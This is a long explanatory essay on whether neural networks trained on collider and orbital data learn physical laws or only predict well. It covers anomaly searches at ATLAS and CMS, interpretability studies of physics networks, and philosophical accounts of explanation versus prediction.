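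All these quantities change smoothly with energy, but the production of new particles can interrupt this. LEP reached 209 GeV, and producing a pair of top quarks requires about 346 GeV. A network trained on LEP data at every available energy would have had no examples of top quarks and no basis for predicting them. Theorists who know the top quark's mass can calculate the energy at which pair production begins and how fast it increases above that energy.

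### Other changes of input

In *One Generator, Any Process*, Bahl, Plehn and colleagues (2026) tested how well networks extrapolate in the mass of a particle. They generated artificial events in which the Z had a mass between 80 and 90 GeV or between 100 and 110 GeV, then asked the networks for events at 95 GeV. A network given the mass as a number put the peak in the right place, but outside the range from 80 to 110 GeV its peaks gradually drifted away from the correct masses. A language model given the mass as text failed even at 95 GeV, apparently because it relied mainly on the last digit.

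They also trained networks on 1,352 kinds of collision and used them to generate events for 139 others, which they specified by the particles involved. A classifier used to distinguish generated events from correct ones had a median AUC of about 0.6 for the new kinds, compared with 0.52 for the old ones. An AUC of about 0.6 is impressive for collisions absent from the training data.

One of the new kinds of collision was two gluons producing a pair of top quarks and a Higgs boson, a final state that appeared in the training data only from a quark and an antiquark. The network correctly made the gluon events symmetric between the two beam directions. But at low masses of the top pair, where the two amplitudes differ most, the network's distribution still resembled the one for quark-antiquark events. Training six times as long did not fix this. The networks also could not produce four or more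 outgoing particles without further training, because they had been trained only on events with two or three.

*Extrapolating Jet Radiation with Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) trained a network on collisions that produced a Z boson and up to six jets, and adapted the training so that the network also generated events with more jets. Some of the resulting distributions were imprecise. The method can work because, in QCD, each additional jet follows nearly the same rule as the last. Networks can extrapolate where a pattern continues. The training data can't guarantee that it does, but in this case physicists knew from theory that it should.

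### The W, the Z and the top quark

Some of the most successful forecasts from theory concerned particles no one had seen. The electroweak theory of the 1960s, now part of the Standard Model, required the neutral Z alongside the charged W. In 1973, physicists at CERN found the first evidence for it in neutrinos that scattered without turning into charged particles. The ratio of such events to ordinary ones gave a rough value for the weak mixing angle θ_w, and the theory links that angle to the masses:

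M_W = √(πα/(√2 G_F)) / sin θ_w ≈ 37 GeV / sin θ_w, M_Z = M_W / cos θ_w

Here α is the strength of electromagnetism, and G_F is a constant that physicists obtain from the muon's lifetime. None of these measurements required enough energy to make a W or Z boson.

*The Discovery of the W and Z Bosons* (Di Lella, 2025) gives the first rough estimates of the masses as 60 to 80 GeV for the W boson and 75 to 92 GeV for the Z. These were enough to show what kind of machine could find the particles, so CERN converted its largest accelerator into a proton–antiproton collider, which reached 540 GeV according to *Memories from the W Boson Discovery* (2023). The first W decays appeared at the end of 1982 and the first Z decays in spring 1983. With the more precise value sin²θ_w = 0.23, the formulas give masses of 78 and 89 GeV, and *Introduction to the Standard Model and Electroweak Physics* (2009) adds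 2 to 3 GeV for quantum corrections. The measured masses are 80.4 and 91.2 GeV.

Those corrections also gave physicists an estimate of the top quark's mass before they had found it. A Z or W can briefly turn into heavy quarks and back, which changes the ratio M_W²/(M_Z² cos²θ_w) from 1 to 1 + Δρ, where

Δρ ≈ 3G_F m_t² / (8√2 π²)

For a top mass m_t of 173 GeV, Δρ is about 0.009. For a given Z mass, this shifts sin²θ_w by about 0.003, more than ten times the error on the value 0.23152 ± 0.00023 that *The Standard Model of Particle Physics* quotes. By 1994, when the measurements were less precise, fits to data from LEP and other experiments pointed to a top mass of roughly 150 to 200 GeV. Physicists at Fermilab discovered the top quark in 1995, and its mass turned out to be about 173 GeV.

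The estimate assumed that no other unknown particles contributed to the corrections. A network trained on the same Z decays might have reproduced the corrections' effect on the data, but it would not have linked that effect to a particle too heavy for LEP to produce.

### When theory forecast particles that did not appear

Theorists have also made forecasts that failed. Before the LHC started, many of them expected it to find new particles besides the Higgs boson, because of an argument known as naturalness. If the Standard Model holds up to some energy Λ, where unknown particles come in, the top quark alone contributes a correction to the square of the Higgs mass of roughly

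3G_F m_t² Λ² / (√2 π²) ≈ (0.27 Λ)²

At Λ = 450 GeV, the correction is as large as the squared mass. At 10 TeV, it is nearly 500 times as large, so something else would have to cancel it to within about one part in 500. Many theorists found such a coincidence implausible and expected new particles within reach of the LHC to cancel the correction. The favourite candidates came from supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner. More than a decade after the Higgs discovery, experiments at the LHC have found no further elementary particle (Vami, 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, on behalf of the CMS Collaboration).

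This forecast was much weaker than the one for the W. The electroweak theory would have been wrong if there had been no W near 80 GeV, whereas naturalness depends on how large a coincidence physicists will accept. Supersymmetric particles can also be heavier than expected without contradicting supersymmetry. The failed forecast therefore counts mainly against naturalness as a guide, and much less against calculations from an established theory. Still, it shows that physicists can also go wrong when they use mathematical theories to predict what lies beyond the data.

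A network trained on earlier collisions would have forecast no new particles at the LHC. The LHC has found no supersymmetric particles, but it did find the Higgs boson, which the network would have missed. The same kind of forecast in 1981 would have missed the W and Z bosons.

### Searching for anything unusual

When theory does not say which particle to expect, physicists can look for events that differ from the rest. One tool for this is the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Its first half squeezes the n input numbers xᵢ into a shorter list, and its second half expands the list into a reconstruction x̂ᵢ. Training minimises

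loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The short list can't hold everything about an event, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training events. It reconstructs typical events well and unusual ones badly, so a large loss marks an anomaly.

In *Search for new phenomena in two-body invariant mass distributions* (2023, journal version 2024), the ATLAS Collaboration applied this method to collisions from 2015 to 2018. It selected 166 million events with an energetic electron or muon and at least one jet, and described each by 1,287 numbers, such as energies and the masses of pairs of particles. The autoencoder compressed these to 200 numbers. It was trained on a random 1 per cent of the events, too few to contain a noticeable number of new particles.

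ATLAS then applied the network to all the events and kept those with high anomaly scores. The loosest of its three selections kept about 1.4 million events, less than 1 per cent of the total. Physicists searched these events for narrow peaks in nine invariant-mass spectra, such as that of a jet and a muon. They had left the nine masses out of the network's input so that the selection would not distort the spectra.

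The largest excess was at 4.8 TeV in the jet–muon spectrum, with a significance of 2.9 standard deviations. Chance produces an excess that large at a given mass about once in 500 cases, and the search covered many masses in nine spectra. The excess also disappeared in the two stricter selections. Sergei Chekanov, a lead author of the study, calls the excess "likely a statistical fluctuation" in Argonne National Laboratory's *Machine learning could help reveal undiscovered particles*.

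The search found nothing new, but it was more sensitive to most of the hypothetical particles ATLAS tried than a search without the network would have been. For pairs of jets with a mass around 0.5 TeV, the selection removed about 90 per cent of the data and kept more than 80 per cent of the simulated signals, which improved the ratio of signal to random variation in the background by a factor of about 2.5. The gain was smaller for particles whose decays resemble ordinary events. The search still relied on physicists' assumption that a new particle would produce an energetic lepton and a peak in one of nine spectra.

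### Later searches

ATLAS has since used a similar method on events with at least four electrons or muons. *Search for Beyond the Standard Model physics with anomaly detection* (2025) reports no significant excess.

CMS searched for pairs of unusual jets with five methods. Three of them train a classifier to separate two samples of recorded events, one of which may contain more of a new signal than the other. If the signal makes up fractions f₁ and f₂ of the samples, the ratio of their densities at any point is

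p₁/p₂ = (f₁r + 1 − f₁) / (f₂r + 1 − f₂)

where r is the density of signal events divided by that of background events. For f₁ > f₂, this ratio rises with r, so a classifier that separates the samples also picks out the signal, even though no event carries a label.

None of the five methods found an excess above 3 standard deviations. In tests with simulated signals, all of them were more sensitive than a search that used only the mass of the jet pair, but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal. Designing a search for the wrong signal can reduce its sensitivity, however. According to Vami, a selection designed for jets with two cores did worse on jets with three cores than no selection at all.

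CMS also runs two anomaly detectors in its trigger, where they can save events that ordinary criteria would discard. In 2024 they selected more than four billion events. ATLAS has a similar trigger, called GELATO, but *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026) describes it as running at one event per second in its first stage, against a target of 500. The events selected by one of the CMS anomaly detectors show clear J/ψ and Z peaks, so the network finds energetic and uncommon events, most of which physicists already understand.

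### From an anomaly to a discovery

An anomaly score does not show what caused it. To test whether they could work out the cause, CMS physicists treated the top quark as if it were unknown. They trained a classifier without labels on jets with masses between 145 and 250 GeV, and it isolated top quarks with a significance above ten standard deviations. They scrambled one input at a time to see which affected the score most. The unusual jets had masses of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three cores, which matches the decay of a top quark into three quarks.

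This is good evidence that physicists could characterise a real discovery. But they had designed the most important inputs to recognise features such as bottom quarks and multiple cores. An unfamiliar particle might differ in ways that physicists have no measure or even concept for.

Physicists also cannot use a score to predict what else they should find. Once they had a W near 80 GeV, they could use the electroweak theory to predict a Z near 90 GeV. They could make no such prediction from the excess at 4.8 TeV alone. To make one, they would have to propose a particle, such as the leptoquark, a hypothetical particle that decays into a lepton and a quark. Because a leptoquark would interact through the strong force, they could calculate how often gluons produce it in pairs and test the result at a collider with enough energy.

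A large loss can come from a new particle or from a detector fault, such as faulty electronics. *Autoencoder-based time series anomaly detection for ATLAS Liquid Argon calorimeter* (2025) uses an autoencoder to look for faults in the ATLAS calorimeter, and the autoencoder found some that the existing checks had missed. CMS also monitors its calorimeter with autoencoders, according to *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025). ATLAS physicists checked their jet–muon events by applying a stricter test for muons. One event near 8 TeV failed the test, while the excess at 4.8 TeV remained as significant as before.

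## Whether an accurate predictor has learned the law

A network that forecasts well might represent the law behind its data, or it might hold a patchwork of rules that give the same answers until conditions change. In the early seventeenth century, for example, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers tides, comets and falling stones. Someone who saw only the predicted positions of one planet could not tell whether they came from Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law.

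### Why accuracy can't settle it

Suppose that a function f(x) exactly fits N measurements, made at the points x₁ to x_N. Then so does

f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_N)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at every measured point. Away from those points, the functions can differ by any amount. More measurements rule out some functions but always leave infinitely many others, so the choice has to come from an assumption. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, relate this to the no-free-lunch theorem. It states that, averaged over all possible functions, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. A method that works well on real problems does so because it favours certain functions, and machine-learning researchers call this preference its inductive bias.

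Different physical laws can also agree on the observed data and disagree elsewhere. A planet on a circular orbit of radius R and period T accelerates towards its star at 4π²R/T². Any law of attraction that gives this acceleration at distance R allows the same orbit, whether the force falls as 1/r² or 1/r³ elsewhere. Choosing between the two requires data from planets at other distances. Kepler found that T² is proportional to R³ across the planets, so the acceleration must fall as 1/R².

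A network doesn't have to use the law, even when the data determine the law. It can predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions or by calculating the force. For a single planet and its star, both methods give the correct position. If a second planet pulls on the first, the orbit is no longer an exact ellipse, and only the force calculation still applies.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

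Vafa and colleagues tested this with a 109-million-parameter transformer. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. The transformer learned to predict the next bin from the previous ones.

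The predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems outside the training data. Vafa and colleagues measured them with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. An R² of 1 is perfect, and the network scored above 0.9999. Its typical error was therefore less than 1 per cent of the typical spread in positions.

They then tested whether the network could use what it had learned to predict forces. If it already calculated something equivalent to the force, it should need only a few examples to output the force. They retrained it on the planets of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from the same share of examples.

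For a larger test, they retrained the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They applied it to five separate samples of systems and used symbolic regression to find a short formula for its predictions in each. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for every sample:

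| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The second can vary by less than a factor of two, while the true force on a planet at 0.3 times the Earth–Sun distance is 19,600 times as strong as at 42 times that distance. The network probably doesn't use these formulas as laws, because a search for a short formula returns its best candidate even when none fits well. But they show that the predictions followed no single simple law. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples for the method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

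One objection is that the orbits don't contain enough information to determine the force. A planet's acceleration is Gm₁/r², where G is the gravitational constant and m₁ the mass of the star, so its own mass has no effect on its path and no network could infer that mass from the positions. This may explain some of the errors in the table, but not the failure on our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. The formula recovered from that network, F ∝ m₁/e^r, was also wrong.

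Their results for the board game Othello suggest why this happens. They trained networks to predict the next move, and about 90 per cent of the top predictions were legal. When they retrained one network to reconstruct the whole board, its board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training on the next move rewards a network only for information needed to predict that move. Similarly, a network can predict a planet's next position without computing the force.

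### Kepler's solution and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the network, and that three changes can correct it.

The first change concerns the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that starts out random, so at first two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal numbers fitted to reproduce a known quantity. The best probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network can't calculate accurate distances, let alone forces. In a simpler test with waves, the error of the learned map followed

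1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

When the network predicted many steps in a row, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set they tried. Vafa and colleagues had previously found that bins worked better.

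The network still didn't arrive at Newton's solution until they made the third change, which limited how far back it could look. For short time steps Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position and M the mass of the sun. Only the last two positions matter. When the network received just those two, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the figure was about 0.9, so the share of the variation that the probe missed was roughly a hundred times larger. But that network encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the network that received two positions. One network had come close to Newton's solution and the other to Kepler's.

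The Kepler-like network also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one further from Newton's law.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn something like a force law, but Liu and colleagues made the task easier. Every orbit had one planet and a sun of the same mass, so the force depended on distance alone. They also chose the two-position limit because they knew Newton's law needs only two positions. The limit is a much weaker hint than the law itself, and most known physical laws have a similar form, but it still came from physics. A linear probe shows only that a network contains some information, not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone also has to know what to probe for.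 Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish verifying a concept that researchers already suspect from discovering a new one, and consider verification usually easy.

### Moving the Z boson inside ShellFlow

ShellFlow's developers, in *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching*, expect mechanistic interpretability to settle whether the network learned physics or only correlations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent and compute. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) separate two steps in such work. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns how that structure relates to existing scientific knowledge.

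ShellFlow represents each particle by 128 internal numbers, called activations, which its six blocks of layers update in turn. A physical quantity might correspond to a direction in this 128-dimensional space. Researchers can test a candidate direction by adding some of it to the activations (steering) and checking whether the quantity changes as expected. They can also remove the direction (ablation) and check whether the network gets worse at producing that quantity.

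ShellFlow's developers tried both in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*. They generated a million muon pairs and calculated how the logarithm of each pair's mass would respond to small changes in the muons' activations after the second block. They did this for each of the 200 steps that turn noise into an event. At each step, they then looked for the direction ξ that maximises

ξᵀΣ_Z ξ / ξᵀ(Σ_Z + Σ_other)ξ

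Here ξᵀΣ_Z ξ is the mean squared response to ξ among pairs within 10 GeV of the Z mass, and ξᵀΣ_other ξ is the same average for all other pairs. The best direction therefore affects pairs near the Z mass strongly and other pairs as little as possible.

If they added α times this direction at every step, the mass of the Z should change from M(0) to approximately

M(α) = M(0) e^(αS)

where S is the average response of the Z pairs, summed over the 200 steps. They calculated S = 0.122. Setting α to 1 should therefore move the peak from 90.6 to about 102 GeV, and setting it to −1 should move it to about 80 GeV. When they generated new events with α between −3 and 3, the peak moved from 62 to 131 GeV, and the value of S that best fitted these shifts was 0.1255. For α between −1 and 1, the numbers of pairs in the histogram bins below 60 GeV changed by less than 4 per cent on average. Random directions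 of the same length left the peak between 89 and 92 GeV.

The method also worked on the paper's other two networks, but it disturbed the rest of the spectrum more in ShellGATr, the one built to respect special relativity.

Steering alone is weak evidence that the network represents the Z as a particle. The group also searched for a direction for pairs between about 30 and 37 GeV, where there is no resonance, and found one that steered their mass about half as strongly. Ablation distinguished the two directions. When the group fixed the activations along the Z direction at their average value, the Z peak became about 18 per cent broader, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for random directions. Doing the same to the direction for 30 to 37 GeV left the spectrum unchanged. ShellFlow therefore uses the Z direction to sharpen the peak, but the peak survived without it, so the network must also produce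 the Z in other ways.

The direction also consists of 51,200 numbers (128 for each of the two muons at each of the 200 steps), whereas the Z mass in the Standard Model is a single number. Steering broadened the peak more than the formula for M(α) implies, because muon pairs responded by different amounts. Directions chosen in two other ways from the same calculations also moved the Z peak, but disturbed the rest of the spectrum much more.

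### Networks that sort jets

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) examines a small version of the Particle Transformer, a widely used network for identifying which kind of particle produced a jet. Rai and Ganguly trained it to tell top-quark jets from jets made by light quarks and gluons. Its 16 attention heads combine information from different particles. To trace how information flowed, the researchers switched off individual heads and copied head outputs between runs on original and altered jets. Six heads were enough to keep 97.3 per cent of the full network's AUC, though about 4 per cent of random sets of six did at least as well.

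Two of the three quarks from a top decay come from a W boson. Linear probes recovered measures of two-core structure in a jet more accurately than measures of three-core structure, although physicists designed the three-core measures for top quarks. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the network mainly detects the W. This is sensible, but a network that relied on it alone could misidentify a W from another source as part of a top quark.

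In *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, Neeraj and Sarkar (2026) applied stricter controls to a public version of the network, which sorts jets into ten classes with an accuracy of 0.746. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. To pass, a feature had to influence the network's output and match a known physical quantity better than features from an untrained network or from scrambled activations. It also had to reappear when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start.

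Of 12,211 features, 917 passed the influence test. Only 259 of these also matched a known quantity, and 37 of those reappeared. None remained after Neeraj and Sarkar corrected for the number of tests. The most serious problem is that 222 of the 259 matching features did not reappear, which means the list of features depends partly on chance.

Removing whole physical quantities gave clearer results. Erasing everything that a linear probe could use to recover 108 known jet quantities lowered accuracy to 0.413, while erasing random information of the same dimension left it at 0.699. The network also relied on jet mass in every repetition of a separate test. It therefore uses much of the information that physicists use, although no single feature can be identified reliably.

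However, the network does not encode this information as the theory does. QCD calculations work best for quantities that stay the same when a particle splits into two parallel ones or emits another of very low energy. Neeraj and Sarkar made such changes to the jets and measured the network's internal values for several of these quantities. The values changed as much as the network's internal value for the number of particles, a quantity that does change when particles split or emit others. So the network uses the quantities, but its internal values for them lack the stability that lets theorists calculate them.

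The network also took advantage of the simulation. Its inputs don't include each particle's type, but the particle's mass can be calculated from its simulated energy and momentum. This is probably why some internal features responded mainly to muons. When Neeraj and Sarkar set all the masses to zero, accuracy fell by 0.106.

### What would count as a learned law

Correct transfer to a new task would be strong evidence that a network has learned the law, provided the network sees only a few examples of that task. With many examples, it could learn the task from scratch. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues failed this test. The generator that Bahl, Plehn and colleagues tested on new kinds of collision came closer to passing.

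If researchers change one internal quantity in a network that has learned a law, everything the law connects to that quantity should also change by the right amount. When the group steered the Z mass in ShellFlow, the muons' momenta shifted to match, as they must for any particle that decays into two muons. The Standard Model also links the masses of the Z and the W, so for a fixed mixing angle, raising the Z mass by 13 per cent should raise the W mass by the same percentage. ShellFlow is unlikely to have learned this connection, because its training data contained only one value of the Z mass.

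Finally, a law uses the same quantity wherever it applies, so a compact internal variable with many uses would be good evidence that a network has learned the law. Failing to find such a variable is weaker evidence that it hasn't, since the jet network clearly uses jet mass even though it spreads the information over many features. Physicists could test this directly for the Z. In the Standard Model, a single Z mass sets the peak for both electron pairs and muon pairs. ShellFlow's developers have steered only muons so far. If the direction they found also moved the electron peak by the same factor, this would suggest that the network has one internal Z mass. If the electron peak stayed at 91 GeV, the network might have learned the two peaks separately.

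## What explanation adds to prediction

Suppose that ShellFlow passed every test, matching every peak and histogram in the recorded data, but nobody could find a law inside it. Physicists could then predict collisions but not explain them. Philosophers debated whether such a predictor would lack anything long before anyone trained one, and an influential early account of explanation implies that it would lack very little.

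### The flagpole and its shadow

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as an argument. Its premises are statements of conditions, C₁ to C_k, and general laws, L₁ to L_r. Its conclusion E describes the event:

C₁, …, C_k and L₁, …, L_r, therefore E

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that the water is hot. The laws are that mercury expands more than glass when heated and that glass conducts heat slowly. The glass therefore expands first, which makes room for the mercury to drop, and then the mercury expands and rises.

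Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need at least one law, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. A prediction has to meet the same requirements. The argument is an explanation if someone knows that the event happened and then finds the premises, and a prediction if they have the premises first. Hempel and Oppenheim call this difference "pragmatic". They add that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, if known in time, would have let someone predict the event.

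An accurate network nearly meets this standard of explanation. Its input supplies the conditions, and the function it has learned amounts to a general statement that outcomes follow a certain distribution whenever the input is x. Because the network is accurate, that statement is true and testable, and the forecast follows from it. The only remaining objection is that the statement is not a law.

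According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true. In two of his examples, the law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure can explain things, but the fact that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald cannot. One natural way to show the difference is to consider cases that never occurred. A gas would have expanded if someone had heated it, but nobody would have lost their hair by joining the board. Physicists have tested ShellFlow only on data with one Z mass and one collision energy, so they do not know whether its learned function is more like a law or a generalisation that happens to be true.

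Most philosophers gave up the idea of a shared form because of a flagpole, an example they usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger. If a pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle a above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan a

A 10-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees therefore casts a 10-metre shadow. The same law gives h = s tan a, so anyone who knows the shadow's length and the angle can deduce the pole's height. Both deductions meet all four requirements, but only the deduction of the shadow's length is an explanation.

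Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, finds a similar problem with time. A newspaper report lets a reader infer details of an accident that no one could have predicted an hour earlier, but it does not explain the accident. Salmon concludes that explanations have to cite causes, which come before their effects, while people can make inferences either forward or backward in time.

The best reply comes from Bas van Fraassen, who argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the direction of an explanation depends on what someone wants to know. In van Fraassen's story, a man built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would fall on a particular spot, so the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower. But the builder's plan for the shadow came before the tower and led to it, so the story fits Salmon's view too. The greater weakness in Salmon's view, which Salmon admits,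 is that no one had yet given an adequate account of causation.

Physicists calculate the mass of the Z boson from the muons it decays into, much as a surveyor might calculate a pole's height from its shadow. In the theory, the Z explains the muons. A generative network learns only how often different values occur together, and for any two quantities a and b,

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b|a) = p(b) p(a|b)

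where p(b|a) is the probability of b given a. The first product suits a world in which a causes b, and the second a world in which b causes a. Both give the same distribution, so a network could match it perfectly without containing any information about which quantity is the cause.

### Eclipses and tides

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, used the history of astronomy to distinguish prediction from explanation in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses by arithmetic from long records, without a theory of what the Sun and Moon were or how they moved through space. The early Greek philosophers of Ionia had theories of the heavens but could forecast very little. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians could forecast very well but lacked understanding.

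One Babylonian rule was that eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. It works because the Moon's orbit is tilted. An eclipse needs a new or full moon close to one of the two points where that orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. The Moon repeats its phases every 29.53059 days and returns to the same crossing point every 27.21222 days, and

223 × 29.53059 = 6,585.32 days

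242 × 27.21222 = 6,585.36 days

The two periods differ by less than an hour, so the Sun, Moon and Earth line up in almost the same way again. The small mismatch shifts each eclipse in a series about half a degree further back along the Moon's orbit, relative to the crossing point, than the last, until the series ends after some 12 to 15 centuries. The geometry therefore shows both why the rule works and when it will fail. Babylonian diaries also recorded the weather, river levels and the price of barley, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show why eclipses should repeat after 223 months when barley prices don't.

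Salmon makes the same point with the tides. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides follow the position and phase of the Moon, but they also knew that they did not understand why. Newton's law of gravity supplied the cause.

A defender of pure forecasting can reply that longer records would also have revealed the drift in the eclipses, and that the Greeks' theory did not make them right. Ptolemy's model, in which the planets move on circles upon circles around the Earth, gave useful forecasts for more than a thousand years although it was wrong about the heavens. Toulmin's example therefore shows that people can forecast without understanding, but not that understanding improves their forecasts.

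### An oracle for every experiment

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the plans of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode at launch. It could not explain why, or how to change the design. To work that out, its users would need to understand how the ship was supposed to work. Deutsch adds that scientists already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment they carry out, so the imaginary one would only save them the expense of doing the experiments.

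The oracle is more useful than Deutsch's argument suggests, because its users could test millions of designs and keep the best. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe computer searches that have found experiments no physicist had thought of, for entangling particles of light and for detecting gravitational waves. Laboratories have built many of these experiments. Understanding why a design works usually takes weeks. A working design can therefore come before its explanation, and Deutsch's argument is too strong if it means that design always requires understanding.

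Trying every design quickly becomes impossible. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ versions, and testing them all would take 40 trillion years at a billion predictions a second. A practical search has to improve designs gradually, and someone has to choose the parts and the goal. Krenn and Champion also imagine an oracle that predicts every particle physics experiment, and write that scientists would not be satisfied with it because they would want to know how it made its predictions.

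A black-box network's predictions for the masses of muon pairs would include a peak at 91 GeV. Users could also get the peak's width from these predictions, but without a theory they would have little idea what they could learn from it.

### What the width of the Z peak reveals

The Z exists for only about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds. In quantum theory, a particle with such a short lifetime has no single sharp mass, and the width Γ of its peak equals ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The more ways a particle can decay, the sooner it does so and the wider its peak. Each kind of decay adds its own share, which for the Z is, to lowest order,

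Γ_f = N × G_F M_Z³ / (6√2 π) × (g_V² + g_A²)

M_Z is the mass of the Z, and G_F is the Fermi constant, which is measured from the muon's lifetime. N is 3 for quarks, which come in three "colours", and 1 for other particles. The couplings are g_A = I and g_V = I − 2Q sin²θ_w, where Q is the particle's electric charge and I is ½ for neutrinos and for up and charm quarks, and −½ for the rest. The factor in front of the brackets, without N, is 0.332 GeV.

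| The Z decays into a pair of | Number of kinds | Width for each kind (GeV) | Total (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos | 3 | 0.166 | 0.498 |
| Electrons, muons or taus | 3 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Up or charm quarks | 2 | 0.285 | 0.571 |
| Down, strange or bottom quarks | 3 | 0.368 | 1.103 |

These add up to 2.42 GeV, against a measured width of 2.495 GeV. Most of the difference comes from gluons that the quarks radiate, which the lowest-order formula leaves out.

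About a fifth of the Z peak's width comes from decays into neutrinos, which escape undetected. Physicists at LEP therefore used the peak to count the kinds of light neutrino. A fourth kind would have made the peak 0.166 GeV wider. The four LEP experiments measured the number of kinds as 2.984 ± 0.008.

A network trained on the same collisions could reproduce the shape of the peak very accurately. It would not connect that shape with the number of neutrino types, because that number is the same for every training event. ShellFlow's peak also includes blurring from the ATLAS detector, so its width is not the width of the Z alone.

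Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. For example, physicists can use the strength of electromagnetism, G_F and the mass of the Z to calculate the mixing angle, the mass of the W and, to a good approximation, every width in the table. Without the theory, they would have to accept each of these as a separate fact.

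Philip Kitcher later proposed counting patterns of argument instead. On this view, the best explanations belong to the set of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. This also offers a reason why the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. People can already explain the size of nearly any object by how it was made or how it grew, so deriving heights from shadows would add another pattern but no new conclusions.

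An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, uses astronomy to argue for the value of unification. It argues that predictions hardly improved when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's, and that the real gain was in how much a single law covered. This leaves out Kepler, whose tables of 1627 were already far more accurate than Ptolemy's. The argument works better for the step from Kepler to Newton.

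Storing many facts together does not make them depend on each other, so ShellFlow is not unified just because one set of parameters produces electrons, muons and jets. Someone could join Kepler's laws and the gas law into one sentence and would still have to accept each separately. The objection that nature itself may not be unified is harder to answer. If it isn't, the preference for a few principles reflects what people find satisfying. Even the Standard Model does not explain the values of its nineteen parameters.

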